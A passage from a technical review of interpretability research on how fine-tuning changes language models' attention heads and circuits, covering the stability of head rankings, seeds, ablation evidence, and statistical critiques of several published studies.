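A list of top-ranked heads can also change with the scoring method, even when it barely changes between samples of data. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a model that reads images by how much attention they gave to the relevant part of a picture. Lists from two halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their top 100 heads. But when Kadir and Sonntag measured attention from different tokens, such as those of the question instead of the last one in the prompt, typically only 49 heads stayed the same. Resampling examples would have made the list look almost certain, because it measures sampling error but not the effect of the scoring method.

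Some of the variation reflects real differences in what the model does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, computed a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that barely overlapped, according to the sentence template. A list averaged over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each, so comparisons before and after fine-tuning need the same mix of templates. Wu and colleagues also improved on EAP-IG by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step of the blend. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, so part of the instability had come from EAP-IG's estimates.

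### Rerunning the fine-tuning

The same fine-tuning recipe can produce different models depending on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of one of the two added matrices. If a head appears on the list only after fine-tuning, there are at least three possible reasons. Training may have made it important, its score may have moved slightly across the cut-off, or this run may have happened to use it where another would not.

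Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether the same heads survive pruning when the random seed changes. They fine-tuned BERT on nine tasks with five seeds each, then repeatedly removed the components with the lowest gradient scores for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Agreement across seeds on which heads survived, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

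This seems to be because most heads had low scores and were about equally easy to remove, so small differences determined which ones were kept. BERT also needs a new output layer with random starting weights for each task. Current language models usually keep their pretrained output layer, so their lists of heads may depend less on the seed.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared the change from fine-tuning with the variation between reruns in a more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it with LoRA on 900 examples of calling software functions, once and then four more times with new seeds. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the residual stream into many features of which only a few are active at a time. Rather than scoring heads, they recorded which pairs of features, one in an earlier layer and one in a later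 layer, were active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest links in each model and measured the distance between models as one minus the Jaccard index.

The fine-tuned models were 0.057–0.061 from the base model and 0.034–0.038 from one another. Fine-tuning therefore had an effect larger than the variation between runs, and the same test on Llama-3.1-8B supported this conclusion. But the reruns were more than half as far from one another as from the base model, so comparing the base model with only one fine-tuned model would have made many run-specific differences look like general effects of fine-tuning.

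The result was much less clear for models trained with DPO for the same number of steps. They were 0.032–0.036 from the base model and 0.030–0.033 from one another, and only one of the four was further from the base model than any two reruns were from each other. This test cannot rule out that DPO caused a small change common to all the runs.

The number of reruns limits how strong such evidence can be. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, the base model would be like one more run. With $k$ reruns there would then be $k+1$ models, each equally likely to stand apart from the rest, so the chance that the base model does is at most $1/(k+1)$. Four reruns therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.2, however large the difference, and reaching the usual 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen, Le and colleagues later ran 20, and the base model stood apart from all of them.

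By the same reasoning, a single head can be missing from the base model's list but present after all five fine-tuning runs by chance. Suppose 64 heads lie so close to the cut-off that each has an even chance of making any list. Each then has a $1/2^6$, or 1/64, chance of missing the first list and making the next five, so about one of the 64 will look like a reliable addition by luck. Comparing the head's scores avoids this problem, because if the score barely changes, the head only crossed a threshold.

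Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model can be compared head by head without matching, because each head starts from the same weights in every run. Models pretrained with different seeds do need matching. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, pretrained small models with different seeds and found that heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match.

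### A stable core and more than one valid circuit

Lists of heads can differ in their less important entries and still share the most important ones. In the BERT experiment, Prasanna and colleagues also tested the model with only the heads and MLP layers that had survived pruning under every seed. For most tasks, these components held 10–26% of the model's weights, yet using them alone lowered performance by only about 10 points on average.

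Heads also tend to be more stable than smaller components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) extracted circuits from ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, with five random seeds. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 individual neurons. Overlap figures for edges, such as those of Méloux and colleagues, may therefore understate how stable head lists are.

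Two different circuits can also both be right. If either of two heads is enough for a task, a circuit with just one of them will reproduce the model's behaviour, whichever head it includes. More examples won't identify a single true circuit, because there isn't one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrated this in small networks, where several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem from the instability they measured, some of which better estimates or more data could remove.

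In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the differences between circuits were mostly of this harmless kind. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. In the largest model, circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits for words of different frequency by 0.366. A researcher with only one circuit for each kind of word would have seen little overlap and might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

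The team then tested each circuit on words from the other frequency groups. Edges found in only one group's circuit helped almost as much on the other groups. In the four larger models, the edges common to most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check the method, the team trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did find separate mechanisms in those models.

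Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way, since their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. This may be because Mahale varied the method and circuit size, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and first confirmed that the circuits worked. So low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits work differently, and a circuit that passes a faithfulness test may not be the only one that can.

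The number of alternative circuits may change during fine-tuning. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A base model is often unsure on a task it hasn't been trained for, so its list may be less stable than the fine-tuned model's. Researchers should therefore measure the stability of both lists.

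### A short protocol

1. Resample the test examples at least 100 times, using the same resampled examples for the base and fine-tuned models. Report each head's range and how often it makes the list, then repeat the analysis with a second scoring method.

2. Fine-tune with several seeds. Attribute a difference to fine-tuning only if the base model is further from the tuned models than they are from one another.

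3. Compare the selected heads with many random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. Kadir and Sonntag measured how far redirecting a set's attention changed the answer, and single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with just one could have come out either way. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random sets when their effect is large or has an unexpected sign. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) set a stricter standard by choosing control heads from the same layer with similar measured properties.

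4. Select the heads on one set of examples and test them on another that shares no questions with it.

5. Before seeing the results, fix the length of the list, the measure of success and the margin by which the selected heads must beat the random ones. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for either outcome, so that neither could be written up as a surprise.

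## Telling new mechanisms from strengthened old ones

A head that matters more after fine-tuning may be doing the work it already did in the base model, with greater effect. It may also have taken on work that no head did before. The reuse explanation predicts the first, and researchers have reported both, along with two other kinds of change:

| Change | What happens inside the model | Evidence that would show it |
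|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The same heads do the same work with more effect | The base model's circuit still performs the task in the tuned model, and its heads keep their functions |
| Reconnection | The same heads matter but take their inputs from different components | Edges enter and leave the circuit while the heads stay |
| Recruitment | Heads that contributed nothing to the task begin to contribute | Removing them hurts the tuned model on the task but not the base model |
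| Wrapping | A small added step alters the output of an old ability | Removing a few units brings the old behaviour back |

A single training run could produce all four.

### Running one model's circuit in another

The best-known case for strengthening is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). In its task, a prompt places seven objects in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the objects would be correct 14% of the time. The base model, Llama-7B, answered 66% correctly, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, answered 67% correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data reached 82%. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, and the team trained FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning.

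They found the base model's circuit by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a large direct effect on the answer, then for heads that feed those, and so on. This gave 90 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. Discarding those that added less than 1% to performance left 72, which form a chain. Five gather information about the sentence that mentions the box, and 20 determine the box's position in the list. Seven carry this position to the end of the prompt, where the other 40 use it to find the object and copy it.

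The team then replaced the output of every head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, leaving the MLP layers intact. Llama still scored 66%. With only the same 72 heads working normally, Vicuna scored 65%, Goat 73% and FLoat 72%, while keeping random sets of equal size gave at most 1%. The base model's circuit therefore recovers 88–97% of each tuned model's accuracy.

These percentages make the old circuit look more complete than it is, because Llama already had most of the accuracy before fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 points over Llama, and the 72 heads account for 7 of them. The same heads account for 6 points of FLoat's gain. More than half of the improvement therefore depends on other heads.

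When Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's circuit, they found 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama's circuit, and inferred that fine-tuning had added components. But they had started with 200 candidates for Goat and only 90 for Llama, so a larger circuit was to be expected. They also ran Goat's circuit in the untuned Llama, where it scored 77%, 11 points above the whole model. So the heads that fine-tuning seemed to have added were already useful in Llama. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads outside the circuit make the right answer less likely. If so, fine-tuning may have worked partly by reducing this interference.

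They also tested whether the heads kept their functions. Suppose one prompt asks about the first box in its list and another asks about the third. If a head carries the box's position, replacing its output on the first prompt with its output on the second should make the model name the third object in the first prompt's list. The position heads had this effect in all four models.

Finally, they inserted outputs from the arithmetic models' heads into Llama on the same prompt. Inserting the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama to the tuned models' accuracy, though those heads may only pass on improvements in earlier components. Inserting the outputs of the heads that carry the position also raised accuracy considerably, so at least some of the gain arises before the final step.

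Nobody had trained these models to track boxes, so a new mechanism for it would have been surprising. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models that accept images, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, on the same task they tested, which was transcribing text, tables and formulas from images. They trained each model with LoRA on 12,000 examples. They scored each attention head by the share of the text for which its largest attention weight fell on the part of the image being transcribed, counting only correct output.

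In each of the six comparisons (two models, three kinds of content), 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads were the same before and after fine-tuning. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.87 to 0.94. In three other text-recognition models, top-20 lists from separate samples of images shared at least 19 heads, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the lists only a little more than resampling would.

Before the fine-tuning, 13 to 17 of these top 20 heads were also among the top 20 for copying a fact out of a long text prompt. Removing the top copying heads badly damaged transcription in both models.

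What changed was how much the model relied on each head. In Qwen3-VL, Huangfu and colleagues removed the top 20 heads for plain text, using both the list from before fine-tuning and the list from after it. Error here is the number of character edits needed to correct the output, divided by its length:

| Heads removed | Added error before fine-tuning | Added error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
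| Top 20 from before | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Top 20 from after | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Random sets, matched by layer | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The two lists differ by only three heads, yet disabling the heads on each list does more damage in the model that list came from. The score measures which positions a head attends to, so it would miss a change in the information the head passes on. The prompts also differed, with long instructions before fine-tuning and short ones after. In this case the difference strengthens the result, because a change of prompt should make the lists less alike, and they are still nearly the same.

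### Connections that change more than heads

Wang and colleagues doubted that results like those for Llama and Goat would hold on tasks the base model does badly, where fine-tuning is most needed. They therefore fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic. The base model solved 47% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100 and 10% of those with numbers up to 500. LoRA with a rank of 32 raised these figures to 97% and 70%.

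Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at each of about ten checkpoints and counted how many components and edges differed between one checkpoint and the next. They averaged each count and divided it by the number of components or edges in the first circuit to get a change rate, which was two to three times as high for edges as for components. Most components stayed in the circuit, those added were mainly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed most in the middle layers. The results were similar for full fine-tuning, for two other methods that train few parameters, and for two larger models. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mostly by altering connections, and they then used the altered edges to decide where LoRA should train more parameters.

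Edges change more than components partly because of the way circuits are built. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one edge. If training replaces 10 of a head's 20 edges with edges to other components already in the circuit, the list of components doesn't change.

Noise also affects edges more. Méloux and colleagues found that the list of edges for one unchanged model can vary considerably with the sample of prompts. The change rate counts every difference between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and comes back counts twice. Extracting two circuits from separate samples at the same checkpoint would show how much of the rate is noise. The number of changes fell as accuracy levelled off, which suggests that training caused some of them, though circuits may also become more stable as a model's predictions become more confident.

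A deeper difficulty in telling reconnection from strengthening is that an edge's score depends on the gradient at the receiving head. If that head's output comes to matter twice as much, the scores of all its incoming edges double, and some rise into the top 5% that Wang and colleagues kept. Their method would then show several new connections, even though the head reads from the same components in the same proportions as before. Dividing each incoming edge's score by the total for that head would help, since those shares change only if some inputs grow relative to others.

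### Old abilities under new behaviour

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small models whose pretraining they controlled, so they knew which abilities each model started with. In one experiment they trained a transformer to count how often a given letter, usually "a", occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a". The model could therefore keep counting "a" and add one.

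They call such an added step a wrapper. If the pretrained ability computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small change in a few components. In this experiment, $f$ counts occurrences of "a" and $g$ adds one.

Three tests supported this account when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was a hundredth of its pretraining value. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's accuracy at counting "a" and lowered its accuracy on the new task. A linear readout could still recover the number of "a"s from the model's internal vectors. When Jain and colleagues retrained the model to count "a", it relearned quickly. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining. If "b" had been rare, it took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a control model that started out counting "b" and had to learn "a".

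They repeated the relearning test with small language models that write children's stories, which they first fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, too few for this gap to mean much by itself. The loss is firmer evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the control models never reached.

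Quick relearning shows that an old ability survived fine-tuning, but not how the model performs the new task. Fine-tuning could build a new mechanism and block the old one, and removing the block would also revive the old behaviour. In the counting experiment, reuse of the old mechanism is the better explanation, because the same few neurons affected both tasks and a shortcut that relied on the old ability worked on the training data.

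When "b" had been rare in pretraining, the model learned to count it properly only if the shortcut failed on some of the training strings and the learning rate was higher, at a tenth of the pretraining value. Jain and colleagues also tested transformers whose weights they had compiled from a program. These still attended to "a" after fine-tuning, except when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. So whether fine-tuning wraps an old ability or builds a new one can depend on the training data and the learning rate, even for the same model and task.

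### Heads that appear only after fine-tuning

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue for recruitment in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Most of their experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on worked mathematics solutions, extracted circuits with EAP-IG every 100 steps, and called a head "emergent" if it was in a trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

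The starting circuit for problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, contained 56 heads. SFT added 34 new heads. About half of them appeared by step 100, and most of the 34 persisted to the end of training. DeepSeek had trained a model of the same size on the output of its much larger R1 model, and that model had 32 new heads. About two thirds of the starting heads remained in its circuit, so Park and colleagues describe the new heads as an extension of the existing machinery.

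Park and colleagues used different prompts for the two sides of this comparison. For the starting model, the clean prompt was a problem followed by the opening of that model's typical answer, such as "To determine the", and the corrupted prompt had the opening of a reasoning model's answer instead. For the reasoning models, they swapped the clean and corrupted prompts. A head that responds to conversational openings like "Okay, so I have this problem" could therefore count as new even if it behaves identically in both models.

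Their own results show that prompts can have this effect. When they traced the 7B DeepSeek model without the marker that opens its reasoning, the circuit contained many more heads. Qwen3-8B, which users can switch between reasoning and answering directly, also used many more heads with reasoning switched off. The weights were the same in both modes, so fine-tuning cannot explain the difference.

The prompts may also explain why so many heads appeared early. If Park and colleagues traced every SFT checkpoint with the reasoning-style prompt, any heads found only because of the prompt would appear at the first checkpoint and persist, which is close to the pattern they found. Tracing the starting model with the same prompt would show how many of the 34 heads remain new.

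### What removing the new heads did

Park and colleagues tested the heads' importance by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 at a time to zero. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the starting model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the two DeepSeek models, including results on the AMC, an easier competition:

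| Heads removed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| New "reasoning" heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Only in the starting circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The paper presents the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 as an example of consistent damage. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from nine correct answers to eight. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard error of about 8 points. The fall on AIME 2025 was larger, from eight correct answers to five. But on the AMC, the small model lost more when the researchers removed the heads that had supposedly dropped out of use.

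In the 7B model, removing the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3, or from 12 problems solved to 16. Removing either of the other sets also raised it by three or four problems. Park and colleagues suggest that some new heads may confuse the model. Since removing heads selected for general knowledge gave nearly the same gain, random variation or a general effect of removing heads seems at least as likely. The comparison did not include random sets of heads from the same layers, which would help distinguish these explanations.

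Park and colleagues found a much larger effect in a separate test of the heads from their own SFT run. Setting about five of these heads to zero reduced the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 0, the AMC score from 38.5 to 0.05 and the MATH score from 56.0 to 0.10. But the scores before removal are those of the starting model, so Park and colleagues apparently removed the heads from that model rather than the fine-tuned one. If so, the model already depended on these heads before SFT, although they were supposed to have become important during it.

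A fall to zero on every test could also mean that zero ablation had broken the model. In a pilot experiment with the 1.5B DeepSeek model, the team instead replaced each head's output with its average. Doing this to five reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and so did doing it to five heads from the starting circuit. The team chose zero ablation partly because using averages distinguished the two groups so poorly. They interpret a large fall only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

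Scaling the heads gave no clearer support. Park and colleagues scaled the outputs of heads in the starting model that had appeared during reinforcement learning. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0 to 60.2, and halving them raised it to 63.0. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3. If the heads contributed steadily to either test, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

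It is also unclear what, if anything, the SFT heads improved. The team reports that after SFT, the 1.5B model failed more problems it had previously solved than it solved problems it had previously failed. It also often replaced a short calculation with a long detour. New heads could explain this change of style, in which case they would be poor evidence of a new ability to reason.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

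Park and colleagues also trained the starting model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This produced 19 new heads with one training set and 20 with another, compared with 34 for SFT. Heads entered and left the circuit during training, and their number roughly followed the reward. At step 2,500 of one run, the circuit apparently contained only one new head. The researchers conclude that SFT accumulates heads, while GRPO searches for a small, useful set.

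The two methods also used different learning rates, $4\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for the main GRPO run, so each SFT step could move the weights much further. Smaller weight changes would leave more heads below the cut-off with either method. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct GRPO brought in many heads after step 500 at an even lower rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, and the pattern looked more like that of SFT. Park and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker mathematical ability, which may have left GRPO with less to refine.

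Another comparison seems to contradict the idea that reinforcement learning changes little. Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, each pair consisting of an SFT model and a version trained further. Two of these versions were trained with GRPO, one with a related method called PPO, and one with DPO. When they analysed the longest stretch they could of each answer to the MATH problems, the average size of the edge scores rose by 7% and 24% after GRPO and by 13% after PPO, but fell by 4% after DPO. Kurtosis fell in all four pairs, so a few extreme edges dominated the scores less.

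Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from sampling. In GRPO and PPO, the model trains on answers it has just written. These vary more than the largely fixed datasets of SFT and DPO, so they may exercise connections that SFT left weak. When the researchers changed how varied the answers were during training, the changes inside the model fit this explanation.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all connections and treated each layer's attention heads as a single unit, whereas Park and colleagues counted individual heads that crossed a cut-off. If reinforcement learning strengthens many connections by 10%, the average rises by 10%, but only the few heads that were already close to the cut-off count as new. The starting points also differed. Zhang and colleagues measured what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has just been through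 SFT on mathematics, so their results can't show which method changes a base model more.

### Competence, thresholds and the word "new"

One explanation for the disagreement is that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms when the base model is competent and has to build new ones when it isn't. But low accuracy alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce new heads. Park and colleagues' starting model solved 13% of the AIME 2024 problems, and Pythia solved 10% of the hardest additions, yet Wang and colleagues found that most of Pythia's components stayed in place. A model can also fail a task while having most of the abilities it needs, so accuracy is a poor guide to what fine-tuning has to add. The best evidence that competence matters comes from Jain and colleagues, who varied how often "b" appeared in pretraining while keeping the model and the task the same. However, their models were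 tiny, and the learning rate also mattered.

Cut-offs probably explain more of the heads that appear to be new. Suppose a head counts as part of a circuit if its score is at least 0.10. During fine-tuning, one head's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and another's from 0.09 to 0.12. Both scores have grown by a third, but the first head would be classed as old and the second as new, because only the second started below the cut-off.

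Huangfu and colleagues also counted the heads that passed a fixed threshold in the text-recognition models. The number rose after fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons, for example from 26 to 34 for tables in Qwen3-VL. The top 20 heads for that task were the same before and after, but anyone who looked only at the count would report at least eight new heads.

Park and colleagues tried to check their list of heads with a graded measure of change. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

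$$E = \frac{I_{\text{post}}-I_{\text{pre}}}{I_{\text{post}}+I_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $I_{\text{pre}}$ and $I_{\text{post}}$ are a head's importance before and after training. Both heads in the example should get 0.14. But the importance values include only edges that pass the cut-off, so the second head would start at zero and get the highest possible value of 1. The measure therefore inherits the problem it was meant to check.

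The studies also use "new" in different senses. Wang and colleagues count a circuit as new if enough of its edges differ, even when most of the heads are the same. Prakash and colleagues accept that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit but count the mechanism as old, because the added heads do the same kinds of work as the original ones. Park and colleagues make a stronger claim than either, describing their heads as "negligible in the base model". The heads' absence from a list of the strongest connections doesn't establish that they were negligible, and the study's own ablations seem to contradict the claim.

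To show that a head is new in this strong sense, researchers would need to test both models on the same prompts. Removing the head from the starting model should do no more harm than removing random heads from the same layer, and removing it from the tuned model should undo much of the improvement. Researchers could also run the tuned model's circuit in the starting model, as Prakash and colleagues did with the circuit from Goat. If the circuit works there, as Goat's did, the heads could already do much of the task before fine-tuning.

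## Testing whether a complex task combines simpler ones

A model may learn a hard task quickly because it already has the simpler abilities that the task combines. Zhao and colleagues claim to see this in the head scores, where the pattern for a complex task looks like a combination of basic patterns. But "combination" can mean three things. Each head's score on the complex task may be a weighted sum of its scores on the basic ones. The model may do the complex task with the heads and connections it uses for the basic ones. Or a model trained only on the basic tasks may be able to do the complex one.

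Neither overlapping circuits nor additive head scores show that a model can combine two skills. Suppose a model must solve a puzzle about chickens and rabbits by writing Python. Its circuit for the puzzle could contain every head it uses for maths and for code, but lack the connection that passes the equation from one to the other. The model would then fail even though the circuits overlap. Head scores can also add up when no example needs both skills. A head score is an average over examples, so if half of a dataset is maths problems and the other half is unrelated Python functions, the dataset's pattern of scores in any one model is exactly the average of the patterns for the two basic tasks.

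### Adding up head scores

To test whether scores add up, Zhao and colleagues took the change in every head's score between the base and fine-tuned models, and used least-squares regression to fit the changes on a complex task as a weighted sum of the changes on basic tasks:

$$\Delta AP^{\text{complex}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta AP^{\text{basic}_i} + \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta AP$ is the table of changes for one task, the $\alpha_i$ are the fitted weights, which they later use to mix training data, and $\epsilon$ is the part the sum doesn't explain. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between heads that the sum explains.

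Their complex task was SGSM, a set of maths problems that the model solves by writing code, and the basic tasks were the other six datasets. GSM8K (school maths) and CodeSearchNet (Python) together gave the best fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. They repeated the test on Infinity Instruct, a large collection of training examples tagged with the skills each one needs. The basic tasks were examples with a single tag, such as law or mathematics, and the complex task was examples tagged with both logical reasoning and programming. The basic tasks for logical reasoning and programming together gave an $R^2$ of 0.95.

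These values sound decisive, but two irrelevant tasks could produce them too. Suppose fine-tuning changes many heads in much the same way whatever the task, so that the changes on any two tasks have a correlation of $r$. Scale each task's changes to have a variance of one, and call them $y$ for the complex task and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the basic ones. By symmetry, the best fit gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weight. Their sum has variance $2+2r$ and covariance $2r$ with $y$, so

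$$R^2 = \frac{(2r)^2}{2+2r} = \frac{2r^2}{1+r}$$

With $r=0.9$ this is 0.85, and with $r=0.97$ it is 0.96. A correlation of 0.98 between every pair of tasks would give the published 0.97 without any special relation between SGSM, maths and code.

Correlations this high are plausible for several reasons, one of which is that signed scores shrink towards zero as training converges. The change on each task is then close to the base model's score with its sign reversed, so the regression would mostly compare the base model's patterns with one another. Zhao and colleagues found that these patterns were more alike than those after fine-tuning.

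Least squares also gives most weight to the few heads with extreme values. If the same ten heads in a 1,024-head model changed by 30 on every task, while the other heads changed by random amounts of around 1, the correlation between any two tasks would be about 0.9, even though the changes in 1,014 of the heads were unrelated. The kurtosis of these changes would be about 80, within the range that Zhao and colleagues found for head scores.

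The printed formula also has no constant term. If the software measured $R^2$ from zero, as is common for regressions without a constant, a general rise in all scores would also count as agreement. When the average change is three times the standard deviation between heads, two otherwise unrelated patterns give an $R^2$ of 0.85 by this measure.

So the evidence is how much better the relevant pair fits than the others. GSM8K and CodeSearchNet came first, which is encouraging, but six basic tasks make only 15 pairs, and MATH with CodeSearchNet would have seemed just as sensible. A random ranking would put one of these two pairs first 13% of the time. The possible gap is also small, because if unrelated pairs already reach 0.96, a perfect combination can beat them by only 0.04.

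Even if an $R^2$ of 0.97 is genuine, the unexplained 3% could include something important. In the example with 1,024 heads, the squared changes add up to roughly 10,000, so 3% is about 300. That is enough for one head to change by 17 on the complex task and on no other. A head that connects the maths to the code would show this pattern.

### Removing what the tasks share

A fairer test would first remove what the tasks have in common, by subtracting each head's average change over all the tasks, and then run the regression on what remains. Unrelated pairs of tasks should then fit badly, though their $R^2$ would be about 0.07 rather than zero, because subtracting the average of seven unrelated patterns leaves a correlation of −1/6 between them. If GSM8K and CodeSearchNet still explained most of what remained of SGSM, this would be much better evidence that SGSM combines them than the original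 0.97. Noise makes up a larger share of the data after the subtraction, so the result should be compared with how well one SGSM run predicts another.

The weights should also work on tasks that weren't used to fit them. Researchers could fit them on SGSM and use the same weights to predict the changes on a different set of problems that need maths and code. With several complex tasks, they could name the expected pair of simpler tasks for each in advance and count how often that pair predicts the changes better than any other.

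Every SGSM example contains an English maths problem and a Python program, so SGSM's pattern might resemble a mixture of those for GSM8K and CodeSearchNet just because the examples mix two kinds of text. A further control would be to train another model on SGSM problems paired with programs for *other* problems, which would keep both kinds of text but break the link between them. If the sum fitted the shuffled data equally well, the fit would be little evidence that SGSM combines the two skills.

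### Uniting the circuits of two arithmetic tasks

Wang and colleagues tested combination at the level of circuits, using two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =". They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared this union circuit with a circuit extracted from the two-step problems directly. The table gives the number of edges that two circuits share among their highest-scoring 100, 500 and 1,000:

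| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The overlap is far above chance. Even in GPT-2 small, which has only 32,491 edges, two random lists of 1,000 would share about 31. But the two lower rows are the wrong comparison for the claim, because they pair basic tasks with each other and leave out the two-step circuit. They show that any two arithmetic circuits have a lot in common, probably including the edges used to read and write numbers. A test of whether the union matters would compare the two-step circuit with the addition circuit alone, and with a union of addition and number sequences. If either matched it almost as well as the original union did, multiplication would have contributed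 little.

It is also hard to say whether an overlap of 470 edges out of 1,000 is high or low. This is a Jaccard index of 0.31, while Méloux and colleagues found an average of 0.56 between circuits for the *same* task from resampled data, in other models. The 530 edges that don't match could include the ones that carry the result of the subtraction to the multiplication, or they could be mostly noise.

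Wang and colleagues then used the union circuit to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B on the two-step problems. Their version of LoRA gives a higher rank to the five layers where the circuit's edges change most. Accuracy was 67.2% when they chose those layers from the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they used the union circuit, and 62.3% when they chose five layers at random. Ordinary LoRA reached 64.7% with more than twice as many trained parameters.

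The union circuit is therefore a usable guide to which layers to train, and using it avoids having to extract a circuit for every new combination. However, the differences in accuracy are small. If the test set had 1,000 problems, as it did for addition and subtraction, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing five of 24 layers also uses very little of the information in a circuit. A more direct test would be to run the union circuit alone on two-step problems, with every other edge patched, and measure its accuracy.

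The same experiment shows that a model's ability on simple tasks may not carry over to a complex task that shares their circuits. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved 47% of the additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100 and 40% of the multiplications and divisions. If it could chain the two steps and its errors were independent, it should have solved about 19% of the two-step problems, but it solved only 0.9%. Harder numbers in the second step may explain some of the shortfall, but its size suggests that the model could not use the first result in the second step.

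### Heads that serve more than one task

A model can combine simpler tasks into complex ones only if it can reuse the same components in different settings. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such reuse in GPT-2 Medium without fine-tuning it. They compared indirect object identification with the Colored Objects task, in which the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must name the colour of one of them, such as the pencil.

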